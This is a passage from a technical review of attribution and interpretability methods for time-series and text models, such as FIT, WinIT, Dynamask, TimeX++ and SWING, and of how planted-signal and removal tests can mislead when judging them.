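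They also rearranged pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, into series of different shapes. The temporal network's maps were readable for one channel of 784 steps, but harder to interpret for two channels of 392 steps or 28 channels of 28 steps. They concluded that saliency maps break down when the data have both a time and a channel dimension, but did not explain why mathematically.

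Some of the maps may have correctly shown which inputs the network used. Suppose a network averages all 50 channels at each step, which is useful when the signal can appear in different channels from one series to the next. If the signal raises ten channels by 1, the average rises by 0.2, which is enough to detect over several steps. The output responds equally to every channel, so a faithful gradient map marks all 50. Its precision is 20%, because only ten of them contain the signal.

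Planting a signal in the data determines which inputs carry information, but networks can still use those inputs in different ways. The comparison with the image network therefore can't show whether a saliency map is wrong or the networks use their inputs differently, because the image network may have learned to treat channels separately.

Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which works on top of any attribution method:

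1. Replace all channels at one time step with zeros, recompute the map, and add up how much its values change. The total is the step's score.
2. For each step whose score exceeds a threshold, do the same with one channel at a time to get channel scores.
3. Multiply the step's score by the channel's score.

Rescaling plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 for a fixed box and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a moving one. The best method without rescaling in the same comparison reached 0.34 for the fixed box and 0.29 for the moving one. Rescaling didn't help SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. Both add random noise, so their maps change even when the input stays the same.

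The gain takes a lot of computation. If a tenth of the 50 steps pass the threshold, the procedure needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 maps instead of one. A faster version needs only 100 because it gives each channel a single score for the whole series, so it can't show that one channel mattered early and another late. Both versions also fill gaps with zeros, which a network may treat as a signal.

### Planted answers in text

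Researchers had run similar tests on text a little earlier. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, Poerner and colleagues (2018) shuffled sentences from many documents and joined them in groups of ten. If a network assigned such a hybrid to the topic "medicine", the word that the explanation method ranked highest should come from a medical document.

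For an LSTM trained on newsgroup messages, the size of the gradient found such a word in 25% of cases, barely more than the 22% for a random choice. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs according to their contributions, working backward layer by layer, found one in 79% of cases. A version of LIME that samples short passages did best, at 83%.

The methods ranked differently in a second task, predicting whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Here the top-ranked word should be the verb's subject. For the LSTM, LRP picked the subject in 86% of cases. The LIME version picked it in at most 67%, about the same as always choosing the word before the verb. It used passages of at most six words, so it couldn't detect a link between a verb and a distant subject.

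In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used an arithmetic task to determine how large each attribution should be, as well as which inputs should receive it. They trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from an earlier one and ignore the rest. The first number's attribution should have a correlation of 1 with its value, and the second's should have a correlation of −1. They also tested the methods by removing words from film reviews. Occlusion scores an input by setting it to zero, and contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's calculation into one word's part and the rest. The removal results are on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words chosen by a variant of occlusion.

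| Method | First number (should be 1) | Second number (should be −1) | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 | 97 |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 92 |

Occlusion and contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but did well in the removal test, while gradient × input passed at subtraction but did poorly in the removal test. The removal test favors occlusion because it repeats occlusion's own calculation, just as the test that redrew regions favored GRAIL. Contextual decomposition has no such advantage, so the difference between the tasks may also matter. All four methods passed when the LSTMs had to add the numbers instead, and sentiment may be closer to addition because the effects of positive and negative words often add up.

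Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed because the LSTMs were always given two numbers in training and behaved unpredictably when one was missing. The success of gradient × input also shows that gradients don't have to fade. To subtract correctly, an LSTM must carry the first number to the end almost undiminished. These sequences had at most 14 steps, though, and each network had a single memory cell. The same group's later *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that LRP's results got worse when the networks had more cells.

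Researchers have since run similar tests on larger models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) released a dataset of verbs with annotated subjects and used it to compare two families of methods, one of which extends LRP to transformers. But a language model may also use other clues, such as the word "few" before a plural, so the subject isn't always the only input it used.

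In a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, described by Sarpong and Commey, researchers plant a telltale word in the training texts, verify that the trained model relies on it, and only then check whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. The second step establishes that the model used the word, which most tests with planted signals only infer. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also used integrated gradients and LIME to detect shortcuts in text classifiers, for comparison with a new method based on attention heads.

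### Why removal tests mislead

In real recordings, researchers don't know in advance which inputs matter, so they test saliency maps by removing inputs and checking whether the network's output changes. But the output may change only because the altered input is unlike the network's training data. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem.

**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well and training a new network, so that it is familiar with the gaps. But the test then evaluates a different network, as Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) point out in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*. Suppose two channels carry the same signal and the original network uses only the first. A correct map marks the first channel. When that channel is removed, the new network learns to use the second and is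 just as accurate, so the map looks wrong. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses a version of this test that trains four types of network on only the highest-ranked time steps. The result shows how informative those steps are, but the original network may have used others.

In the 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues knew how they had generated the background, so they could fill gaps with new values from its true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution of real heartbeats, so a generator can only approximate it. The choice of filler can reverse a ranking, as it did for Menadjiev and colleagues.

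In 2023, Turbé and colleagues added copies of the series with gaps in them to the original training data. The network being tested is then the same one that makes the predictions, and it was trained on series with gaps. This method requires control over training, so it can't be used to test a network that has already been trained.

A large fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a map is correct, even with the right filler. In the 2020 benchmark, the methods that caused the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall. An unchanged output doesn't prove that a map is wrong either, because the remaining inputs may contain the same information.

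Scores also depend on how the inputs to remove are chosen. Löffler and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, which locates important regions from a convolutional network's later layers, scored highest when they removed the top-ranked points individually, but comparatively low when they removed a continuous stretch around the highest point. Removal tests are still standard. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), for example, scores attributions for language models partly by how much less probable a text becomes when the five top-ranked sources are removed.

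### When the class determines the score

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports another problem with removal scores. The same attribution method can get a high score for one class and a low score for another, and averaging the two hides the difference.

To find the cause, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, made eight datasets of single-channel series with 150 steps. Each series contained a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, at a random place in the noise. Both classes had the same kind of feature, but in class 1 it was either twice as high or twice as long as in class 0. Two types of convolutional network, ResNet and InceptionTime, learned to tell the classes apart. The study scored three attribution methods in two ways:

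- The planted-answer score is the area under the precision–recall curve, rescaled so that random marks get 0 and perfect marks get 1.
- The removal score is the network's confidence after removing low-ranked steps minus its confidence after removing equally many high-ranked steps, averaged over the number removed.

The planted-answer score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the removal score was higher for class 0 in six. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A researcher who had only the removal score would therefore often have been wrong about which class had the better maps.

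These figures average over both networks, which hides a difference between them. For sine waves of different heights, the removal score favoured class 0 in all six comparisons with ResNet, but class 1 in five of the six with InceptionTime. The planted-answer score favoured class 1 in every comparison, so the two scores contradict each other for ResNet but mostly agree for InceptionTime.

Default predictions may be the cause. As described earlier, Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that most classifiers confidently choose one class when the input is all zeros. If a network assigns damaged series to class 1, removing any part of a class 1 series leaves the network's confidence high, so even a perfect map gets a low removal score. Maps for two networks with different defaults would then score low on different classes.

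The planted-answer score can also be disputed. It penalises a map that misses part of the feature, but a network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone. Baer and colleagues suggest that this is why both scores were low for level shifts. They tested only simple series with one feature each, and didn't test any attribution methods designed for time series.

### Good averages and unreliable maps

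A doctor needs an explanation for one patient, so a method that works well on average may not be good enough. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. On artificial series, removing the 15% of time steps that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the network's score by an average of 0.66. The score fell sharply for some series, where the top-ranked steps clustered on the burst of fast waves that determined the class, but it hardly changed for others, where those steps were scattered over the whole series.

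Wei and colleagues therefore examine how the falls are distributed. They use skewness, which shows whether most falls are large with a few small exceptions, and kurtosis, which is high when the falls cluster tightly. Kurtosis alone can mislead, since KernelSHAP sometimes scored well on it because nearly all its falls clustered around zero.

On 20 public datasets, KernelSHAP had the worst average removal scores for all three types of network. Shapley values estimated from random orders of the inputs were the most reliable overall. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's poor scores probably come more from its sampling errors than from a fault in the values themselves. A fall may also be small because the network was very sure of its prediction. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained one network to give better-calibrated confidence. The falls became more uniform, but the ranking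 of the methods didn't change.

Maps can also be stable because they are insensitive to what the network has learned. When Löffler and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer, the maps from LRP, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM often stayed much the same.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested saliency maps by changing the input. In one test, they swapped two channels and expected the saliency to move with them. But unless the network learns the new order, it processes blood pressure as if it were heart rate, so a map that doesn't follow the swap may be correct.

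In the other test, they placed a stretch of real data in the first, middle or last third of a longer window and filled the rest with noise. They then checked whether a map ranked the real values in the same order in each position. Across five datasets and three attribution methods, the average rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.995 for LSTMs, but only −0.20 to 0.63 for temporal convolutional networks and transformers. A map that always ranks later steps above earlier ones would also score high, and vanishing saliency produces such maps, so the high LSTM scores don't necessarily mean that LSTMs are the easiest of the three to explain.

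## Which attribution methods were designed for time, and how well do they work?

Some intensive-care models update a patient's risk every few minutes, so they make thousands of predictions about the same patient, and a single blood pressure reading can affect many of them. Most of the planted-signal tests instead used networks that read a whole recording and make one prediction. Researchers have built several attribution methods for models that make repeated predictions, and the weaknesses of general-purpose methods are clearest in intensive care.

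### Fourteen methods on two patients

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained a small transformer on 23,643 hospital stays to predict whether a patient's circulation would fail within 12 hours. Their data came from HiRID, a collection of intensive-care records with 231 measurements every five minutes for up to a week, so a full week has 2,016 steps and 465,696 values. A mask was meant to keep each prediction from using later observations. They then made heat maps for two patients with 14 attribution methods and found three problems.

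- Maps for adjacent times didn't fit together. During a period of circulatory failure, gradient and removal methods gave clearly different maps for predictions only five minutes apart. The gradient maps also put nearly all the credit on the latest step and left the past almost empty.
- Methods that remove or shuffle inputs gave credit to observations made after the prediction.
- Scores jumped between neighbouring steps, even in maps from FIT, a method designed for time series.

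The attribution methods probably didn't cause the second problem. If the mask works, a later observation can't change an earlier prediction, so removing that observation should give a score of exactly zero. Any other score points to a leak in the network, an error in the calculation, or a colour scale that magnifies rounding errors. The network could leak because this type of transformer groups several steps into a segment, and a mask that only separates segments would let a step use later steps in its own segment.

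The first problem is harder to judge. Yadav and Subbian expected similar maps because a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes, but the network's prediction may have changed more than the patient's condition did. They don't report how much the predictions or the maps changed.

They recommend methods that learn a mask, such as Dynamask, because these gave smoother maps whose scores rose before the failure began. However, Dynamask rewards smoothness when fitting the mask, so the smoothness of its maps is not evidence that they match the model. Dynamask also produced one map for the whole stay, so there were no adjacent maps to disagree.

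Both patients had complete records and more than one period of failure. Two cases are enough to show that these problems can occur, but not how often or which method they affect most. Yadav and Subbian also judged the maps by eye and did not score their faithfulness.

### FIT: which new reading explains the change?

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which asks how much of the latest change in a prediction one new reading explains. Let Pₜ be the model's prediction at time t, Pₜ₋₁ its previous prediction, and Pₛ its prediction from the full history plus only the new reading s. The score is

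FIT(s, t) = KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) − KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₛ)

KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. The first term measures how far the prediction moved, and the second measures how much of that movement remains unexplained when the model receives only s.

To calculate Pₛ, FIT keeps the history and the reading s but hides all other new readings. A generator trained on the same data draws plausible values for the hidden readings, and FIT averages the model's predictions over these draws.

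Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 20% to 80% when a new heart rate and a new blood pressure arrive. The first term is 0.83. If the heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 70%, the second term is 0.03 and the heart rate scores 0.81 (calculated from the unrounded terms). If the blood pressure alone would have raised the risk only to 25%, the blood pressure scores 0.17.

Because FIT hides the other readings, it measures whether a reading is sufficient to produce the change, not whether it is necessary. If the risk rises only when two readings are both abnormal, neither may move the prediction much by itself, so both can score close to zero. FIT can also credit a reading that the model ignores. For example, if heart rate predicts blood pressure, knowing the heart rate helps the generator draw the right blood pressure, so heart rate gets a positive score even if the model doesn't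 use it.

When a patient's predicted risk stays at 90%, the first term of FIT's score is zero, so no reading can score above zero. FIT's scores should therefore jump when the prediction jumps. The uneven FIT maps that Yadav and Subbian found may correctly reflect changes in the prediction.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial data with known answers. In the Spike dataset, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three series. FIT's area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC, with a maximum of 1) was 0.87, while a version of occlusion that draws replacement values from the data scored 0.93. In the State dataset, where a hidden state determines which series controls the label, FIT scored 0.17 and the next-best method scored 0.04.

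The State result depends on a debatable answer key. The label depends on the controlling series at every step, but the key marks that series as important only when the state changes. Gradient methods lost points for continuing to highlight it afterwards.

FIT's results on clinical data were mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a collection of records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston, and removed the 50 readings that each method ranked highest for each patient. For a model that predicted death, removing FIT's choices lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next-best method. For a model that predicted treatments such as ventilation, removing FIT's choices lowered the AUC by 0.050, a smaller drop than every gradient method produced. These tests used only patients whose predictions changed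 a lot, the situation FIT was designed for.

### WinIT: effects that arrive late

FIT scores a reading only by its effect on the prediction made at the same time. If a spike takes two steps to affect the prediction, FIT measures no effect when the spike occurs. By the time the prediction changes, the spike is part of the history and FIT no longer scores it.

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), from Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, follows each reading's effect over a window of later predictions. Unlike FIT, it hides the feature that it scores. Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at time b when all of the feature's values from a to b are missing:

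i(a, b) = ‖P_b − Q_ab‖₁

P_b is the original prediction, Q_ab is the average prediction after a generator has filled the gap, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. The effect of the single reading at time a on the prediction at time b is then

I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

WinIT averages I(a, b) over the N predictions from time a onward to get one score for the reading.

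The subtraction separates the effects of neighbouring readings that contain similar information. Suppose a spike at step 5 changes the prediction at step 7. Hiding steps 5 to 7 removes the spike, but hiding steps 6 to 7 leaves it, so the difference for step 5 is large. For step 4, both hidden ranges include the spike, so the two terms cancel. For step 6, neither range includes it, so both terms are small.

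Leung and colleagues tested this with Delayed Spike, a version of Spike in which the label changes two steps late. WinIT's AUPRC was 0.996 and FIT's was 0.002. The window has to cover the delay, so WinIT's results improved until the window length N reached 3, which covers the current step and the two before it, and then levelled off. Computation time grows in proportion to N.

WinIT measures the difference between predictions directly, although Leung and colleagues also tried KL divergence. The choice mattered little on MIMIC-III, where removing the 50 highest-ranked readings lowered the AUC by 0.076 with the direct difference and 0.072 with KL divergence.

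In Leung and colleagues' main removal test on MIMIC-III, removing the readings WinIT selected lowered an AUC of 0.81 by 0.099, compared with 0.082 for Dynamask, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. But this test overwrites both the selected reading and every later value of the same feature. Selecting an early reading therefore erases much more data than selecting a late one, and integrated gradients mostly selected late ones. When Leung and colleagues repeated the test with two rules that erase less data, WinIT still ranked first, but the order of the gradient and removal methods below it changed.

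### Dynamask: learning what to keep

Dynamask, introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, needs no generator. It gives every value in the series a number m between 0 and 1 and fades the value towards a local average μ:

new value = m × x + (1 − m) × μ

If a heart rate is 120 and its local average is 90, then m = 1 keeps 120, m = 0.5 gives 105 and m = 0 gives 90. Dynamask starts with some mask, runs the model on the faded series, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

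prediction error + λ₁ × ‖sort(M) − rₐ‖² + λ₂ × Σ |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|

The prediction error measures how far the model's output has moved from the original. The second term controls the size of the mask. The user chooses a fraction a of the values to highlight, and rₐ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with ones making up that fraction. With four values and a = 0.25, rₐ is 0, 0, 0, 1. A mask of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0 becomes 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 when sorted, and its penalty is the sum of the squared differences from rₐ, which is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. This term also pushes the mask's scores towards 0 or 1.

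The third term in Dynamask's objective penalises abrupt changes over time. Ten separate highlighted steps incur a penalty of 20, because each adds one jump up and one jump down, but a block of ten neighbouring steps incurs a penalty of only 2. If the model uses ten isolated readings, weighting this term heavily can make Dynamask highlight the wrong ones.

Dynamask searches for a small set of values that preserves the prediction. When two readings contain the same information, it can keep one and discard the other, even if the model uses both. It fades a reading by blending it with a local average, which can include later values, so fading a reading at 12:00 may bring in information from 12:05. An option to average only past values avoids this.

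Dynamask is hard to compare with other methods because its scores are nearly binary. Many values share the same score, so its precision–recall curve has few points. Leung and colleagues first joined these points with straight lines, which gave Dynamask the best AUPRC of all the methods on State, 0.278. Without the lines, its AUPRC was 0.038, while the other methods' results hardly changed.

### TimeX++ and the information bottleneck

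Dynamask must fit a new mask for every series. TimeX++, first released in 2024, instead trains a network to produce masks for any series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, from August 2026, extends TimeX++ and sets out the theory.

An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that retains what is needed for the output. If X is the series, X′ the part to keep and Y the prediction, the aim is to minimise

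I(X; X′) − α × I(X′; Y)

I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount that knowing A reveals about B. The first term favours keeping little of the series, and the second favours keeping what determines the prediction. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long series, so TimeX++ replaces them with terms that a network can learn from:

1. One network gives each value a probability π of being kept, and draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities.
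2. TimeX++ fills the discarded positions with random values typical of the dataset, which gives a rough reference series.
3. A second network turns the original series and the mask into a smoother, more realistic one.
4. The model under study reads this new series. Training penalises both networks if the prediction changes, if the new series is unlike real data, or if it strays far from the reference.

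Two further penalties apply to the mask. One discourages abrupt changes, much as in Dynamask. The other charges each value

π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r))

The number r is a target for π, the probability of keeping a value. The August 2026 paper describes this penalty as a way to keep masks small and decisive, but it uses r = 0.5 for attribution. At that setting, the penalty is zero when π = 0.5 and 0.69 when π is 0 or 1, so it pushes unneeded values towards a 50% chance of being kept and doesn't favour discarding them. The framework also produces counterfactuals, which are altered series that change the model's prediction. For these it uses r = 0.1, which makes the penalty 2.30 for keeping a value with certainty and only 0.11 for discarding it with certainty.

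The paper compared the methods on a transformer classifier, using four artificial datasets and one of real heartbeats. The table gives the AUPRC. TimeX is the predecessor of TimeX++.

| Dataset | TimeX++ | TimeX | Integrated gradients | WinIT | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
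| LowVar | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| ECG | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

TimeX++ ranks first on all five datasets, but integrated gradients, which was not designed for time series, beats WinIT and Dynamask on every one. Leung and colleagues had found the opposite on Spike, where WinIT scored 1.00, Dynamask 0.50 and integrated gradients 0.38.

How often the models predict may explain part of the reversal. In Spike, the model gives a new prediction at every step, and the correct attribution is the moment that changed the prediction. The classifiers in the August 2026 paper give one label for a whole series. WinIT scores only readings within N steps of a prediction, so with a single prediction at the end and N = 10, it would not score anything before the last ten steps.

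The scores also depend on the network being explained. With a convolutional network in place of the transformer, integrated gradients scored 0.99 on FreqShapes and TimeX++ scored 0.91. With an LSTM, TimeX++ fell from 0.76 to 0.41 on SeqComb-MV, though it still ranked first.

On real data without known answers, the paper removed the tenth of the values ranked most important and measured how well the classifier performed. On brain recordings from the Epilepsy dataset, the classifier scored 0.85 when averages replaced the values TimeX++ chose, but 0.36 when zeros did. Replacing randomly chosen values gave 0.94 with either filler. Most of the apparent success with zeros therefore comes from the filler, not from which values TimeX++ chose.

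After 3 to 15 minutes of training, TimeX++ explained the Epilepsy test data in 0.2 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for integrated gradients and 371 seconds for Dynamask.

The counterfactual version of TimeX++ partially checks the masks, because it can change only the values that the mask selects. On heartbeats, it changed 8% of the values and produced the intended class in 85% of cases. CoMTE, an older method, succeeded every time but replaced the whole series. TimeX++ made fewer but larger changes, with a root-mean-square-style distance about twice CoMTE's, so some of the altered heartbeats may be unrealistic.

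### False credit and missed influence

An attribution method can credit an input that the model doesn't use, or miss one that it does. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* reports that some methods adapted to time, such as TimeSHAP and temporal integrated gradients, give false credit, while FIT, WinIT and Dynamask miss real influence. In the two-step models described earlier, none of these three gave X₁ false credit, but under f₂, which uses X₁, FIT and WinIT scored it zero and Dynamask only 0.01. The July 2026 paper concludes that the three are the most promising starting point because they replace missing values with realistic ones.

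The zeros are weak evidence for this, because a program that always returned zero would get the same results as FIT and WinIT. FIT's formula needs an earlier prediction for comparison, and none exists for X₁, the first value in the series. The paper also describes FIT as hiding the feature it scores, but FIT hides all the others, and a series with only one variable has no other features.

WinIT's formula gives different numbers from those in the paper. Suppose β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5, X₁ and the noise follow standard normal distributions, and the generator is perfect. Under f₁, hiding both values changes the forecast by 0.89 on average. Hiding only X₂ changes it less, by 0.80, because X₁ helps the generator predict X₂. The difference, 0.09, is X₁'s score. The same calculation for the other models gives the last column below.

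| Model | Correct score for X₁ | Reported for WinIT | From WinIT's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| f₂ | above 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| f₃ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

By its formula, WinIT should detect the direct influence under f₂ and give false credit under the other two models. Under f₃, X₁ gets all the credit for a forecast that depends on X₂, because X₂ can be inferred exactly from X₁ and hiding X₂ alone changes nothing. The reported zeros most likely arise because the generator predicts from past values and X₁ has none, so the software may have left X₁'s score at the default.

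Dynamask's 0.01 could result from its size penalty. With two inputs and a target fraction of one half, the penalty favours a mask that keeps one input and drops the other. X₂ has the larger weight in f₂, so Dynamask would keep X₂ and give X₁ a score near zero, whether or not the model uses X₁.

Results on larger datasets show the same trade-off between the two errors. The August 2026 paper averages precision (the share of highlighted values that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant values that are highlighted) over all cut-offs. On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.10, so what it highlighted was usually relevant, but it missed most of the signal. TimeX++ had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.41. On FreqShapes, however, Dynamask's recall was higher than its precision.

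Changing a penalty can make a method miss fewer important points but wrongly mark more unimportant ones. In the August 2026 paper, removing the penalty that keeps the generated series near its reference raised recall on heartbeats from 0.46 to 0.63 but cut precision from 0.73 to 0.14. On real data, there are no known correct attributions to guide the choice of penalty strength.

Attributions from methods that use a generator depend on how well it predicts. If a patient's temperature changes slowly, a good generator can reproduce the latest reading from earlier ones. Hiding that reading then has almost no effect, and WinIT assigns it little importance even if the model relies on it. A bad generator can make a reading seem too important, because the model may react to the unrealistic values it draws. WinIT's generator also ignores the current values of other features, so it may combine a normal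 heart rate with a collapsing blood pressure.

Whether it is worse to miss an input the model uses or to highlight one it doesn't depends on the use. An engineer looking for the cause of a false alarm can tolerate a few missed inputs if the highlighted ones are right. An auditor checking whether a model uses a patient's insurance status can't, because a score of zero would lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't use it.

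### Explaining why a risk changed

Doctors often want to know why a patient's predicted risk has just changed. If the risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%, an attribution map of the latest prediction will mostly show why the risk is still high, not what improved. *DeltaSHAP* adapts Shapley values to explain such changes, and *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to 14 existing methods.

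One approach to explaining a change in prediction defines a function g as the latest prediction minus an earlier one, and applies each attribution method to g as if it were an ordinary model. For methods such as integrated gradients with a fixed replacement value, this is the same as subtracting the earlier prediction's attribution map from the latest one's. The scores then add up to the change in predicted risk, and they separate into three parts: new readings, old readings that have left the model's window, and readings in both windows whose effect has changed. Subtracting maps doesn't work for Dynamask, because it optimises each mask separately.

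Kim and colleagues also propose SWING, a version of integrated gradients that uses the patient's own recent past as the replacement value. When integrated gradients starts from zeros, it passes through inputs no patient would produce. SWING instead moves from the previous window of readings to the current one, passing through each real window in between when the interval is longer. It repeats the calculation from two starting points and averages the results so that the scores still add up to the change in the prediction.

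The methods were tested on an LSTM that predicts deterioration in MIMIC-III patients. The first two columns show how much the prediction changed, in thousandths, when the 50 highest-ranked or the 50 lowest-ranked values were removed. The third shows the correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of removal.

| Method | Highest-ranked removed (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked removed (lower is better) | Correlation |
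|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 29.2 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 33.6 | 0.17 |
| Dynamask | 11.7 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| TimeX++ | 11.1 | 34.2 | 0.03 |
| FIT | 3.4 | 35.5 | 0.06 |

TimeX++ does much worse here than in the August 2026 paper, and integrated gradients beats it on all three measures. WinIT comes second in the first column, which fits its design for repeated predictions, but FIT has the same advantage and does badly.

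The second column casts doubt on the whole comparison because, for all 14 existing methods, removing the values ranked least important changed the prediction *more* than removing those ranked most important. Either all 14 methods rank values badly, or the measure doesn't capture importance well.

The test also favours SWING. Kim and colleagues fill each gap with the feature's previous value, because zeros and averages gave less realistic inputs. But when SWING explains a change between adjacent steps, it also starts from an input in which each reading is replaced by the one before it. The method and the test therefore use the same replacement values, as in GRAIL's test with redrawn regions.

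A later test outside medicine did not confirm SWING's lead. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) used SWING to explain changes in anomaly scores for data-centre equipment, then changed inputs directly and compared the effects on 50 temperature targets.

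## What can be learned by looking at neurons and attention maps?

Inspecting a network's neurons, memory cells or attention heads avoids many of the problems of attribution because it needs no replacement values. However, the result depends on the researcher's judgement of what each part has learned to detect.

### Colouring text by one memory cell

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1. Some cells were easy to interpret. One started high on each line and fell steadily until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one rose with the depth of indentation.

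The quotation cell stayed on throughout a quotation of about 230 characters, although training propagated gradients back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

They also tested the whole network's predictions. In Linux code, a closing brace can come hundreds of characters after its opening brace. When the two braces were close together, the LSTM predicted the closing brace only slightly better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, but it did clearly better when they were further apart. The network must therefore keep some record of open braces, though this test can't show which cells hold it.

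Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) write in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* that only around 10% of cells were readable. They attribute this figure to Karpathy and colleagues, whose 2015 paper gives examples but no count. To search more systematically, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained decision trees to predict a cell's value from the preceding characters. In a hybrid model with ten LSTM cells, most cells tracked comment symbols, which suggests that the network spread this information over several cells.

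With transformers, researchers more often list a neuron's top-activating examples. They run a large collection of sentences through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and look for something the first ten or so have in common. They also draw attention as lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. These drawings show that some heads link each word to its neighbours and others pick out rare words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that when Voita and colleagues removed heads of both kinds, the heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while the rare-word heads had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

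### Why a striking picture proves little

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition. They mainly object that researchers rarely state what they would expect to see if their interpretation were wrong. The largest single-layer LSTM in the 2015 study had 512 cells, and a search through that many will probably turn up a few that match something in the text by chance. Without a baseline, such as the number of readable cells in an untrained network, researchers can't tell how many matches would be surprising.

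A vivid picture gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network accurately. Researchers can also select examples that fit their idea, even without meaning to. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own expectations in an inkblot. The remedy is to quantify claims about the network, since nobody can look at enough neurons and inputs to verify them by eye.

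They consider finding a neuron that responds to some feature a weak result, unless there was good reason to doubt that such a neuron existed. Karpathy and colleagues had such a reason, because they trained their network on 100-character stretches, which might never have produced a cell that tracks longer quotations. Finding that cell is therefore good evidence of what training can produce, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the cell.

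In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict text and found a neuron in it whose activation followed the text's sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest later switched the neuron off, and the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The penalty did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it.

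Other evidence suggests that selective neurons are important. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that such tests are limited, because a network trained with a neuron may fail without it even if training could have produced an equally good network that never had that neuron.

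### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether the examples that most activate a neuron consistently show what it represents. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its final layer can represent a whole sentence as 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

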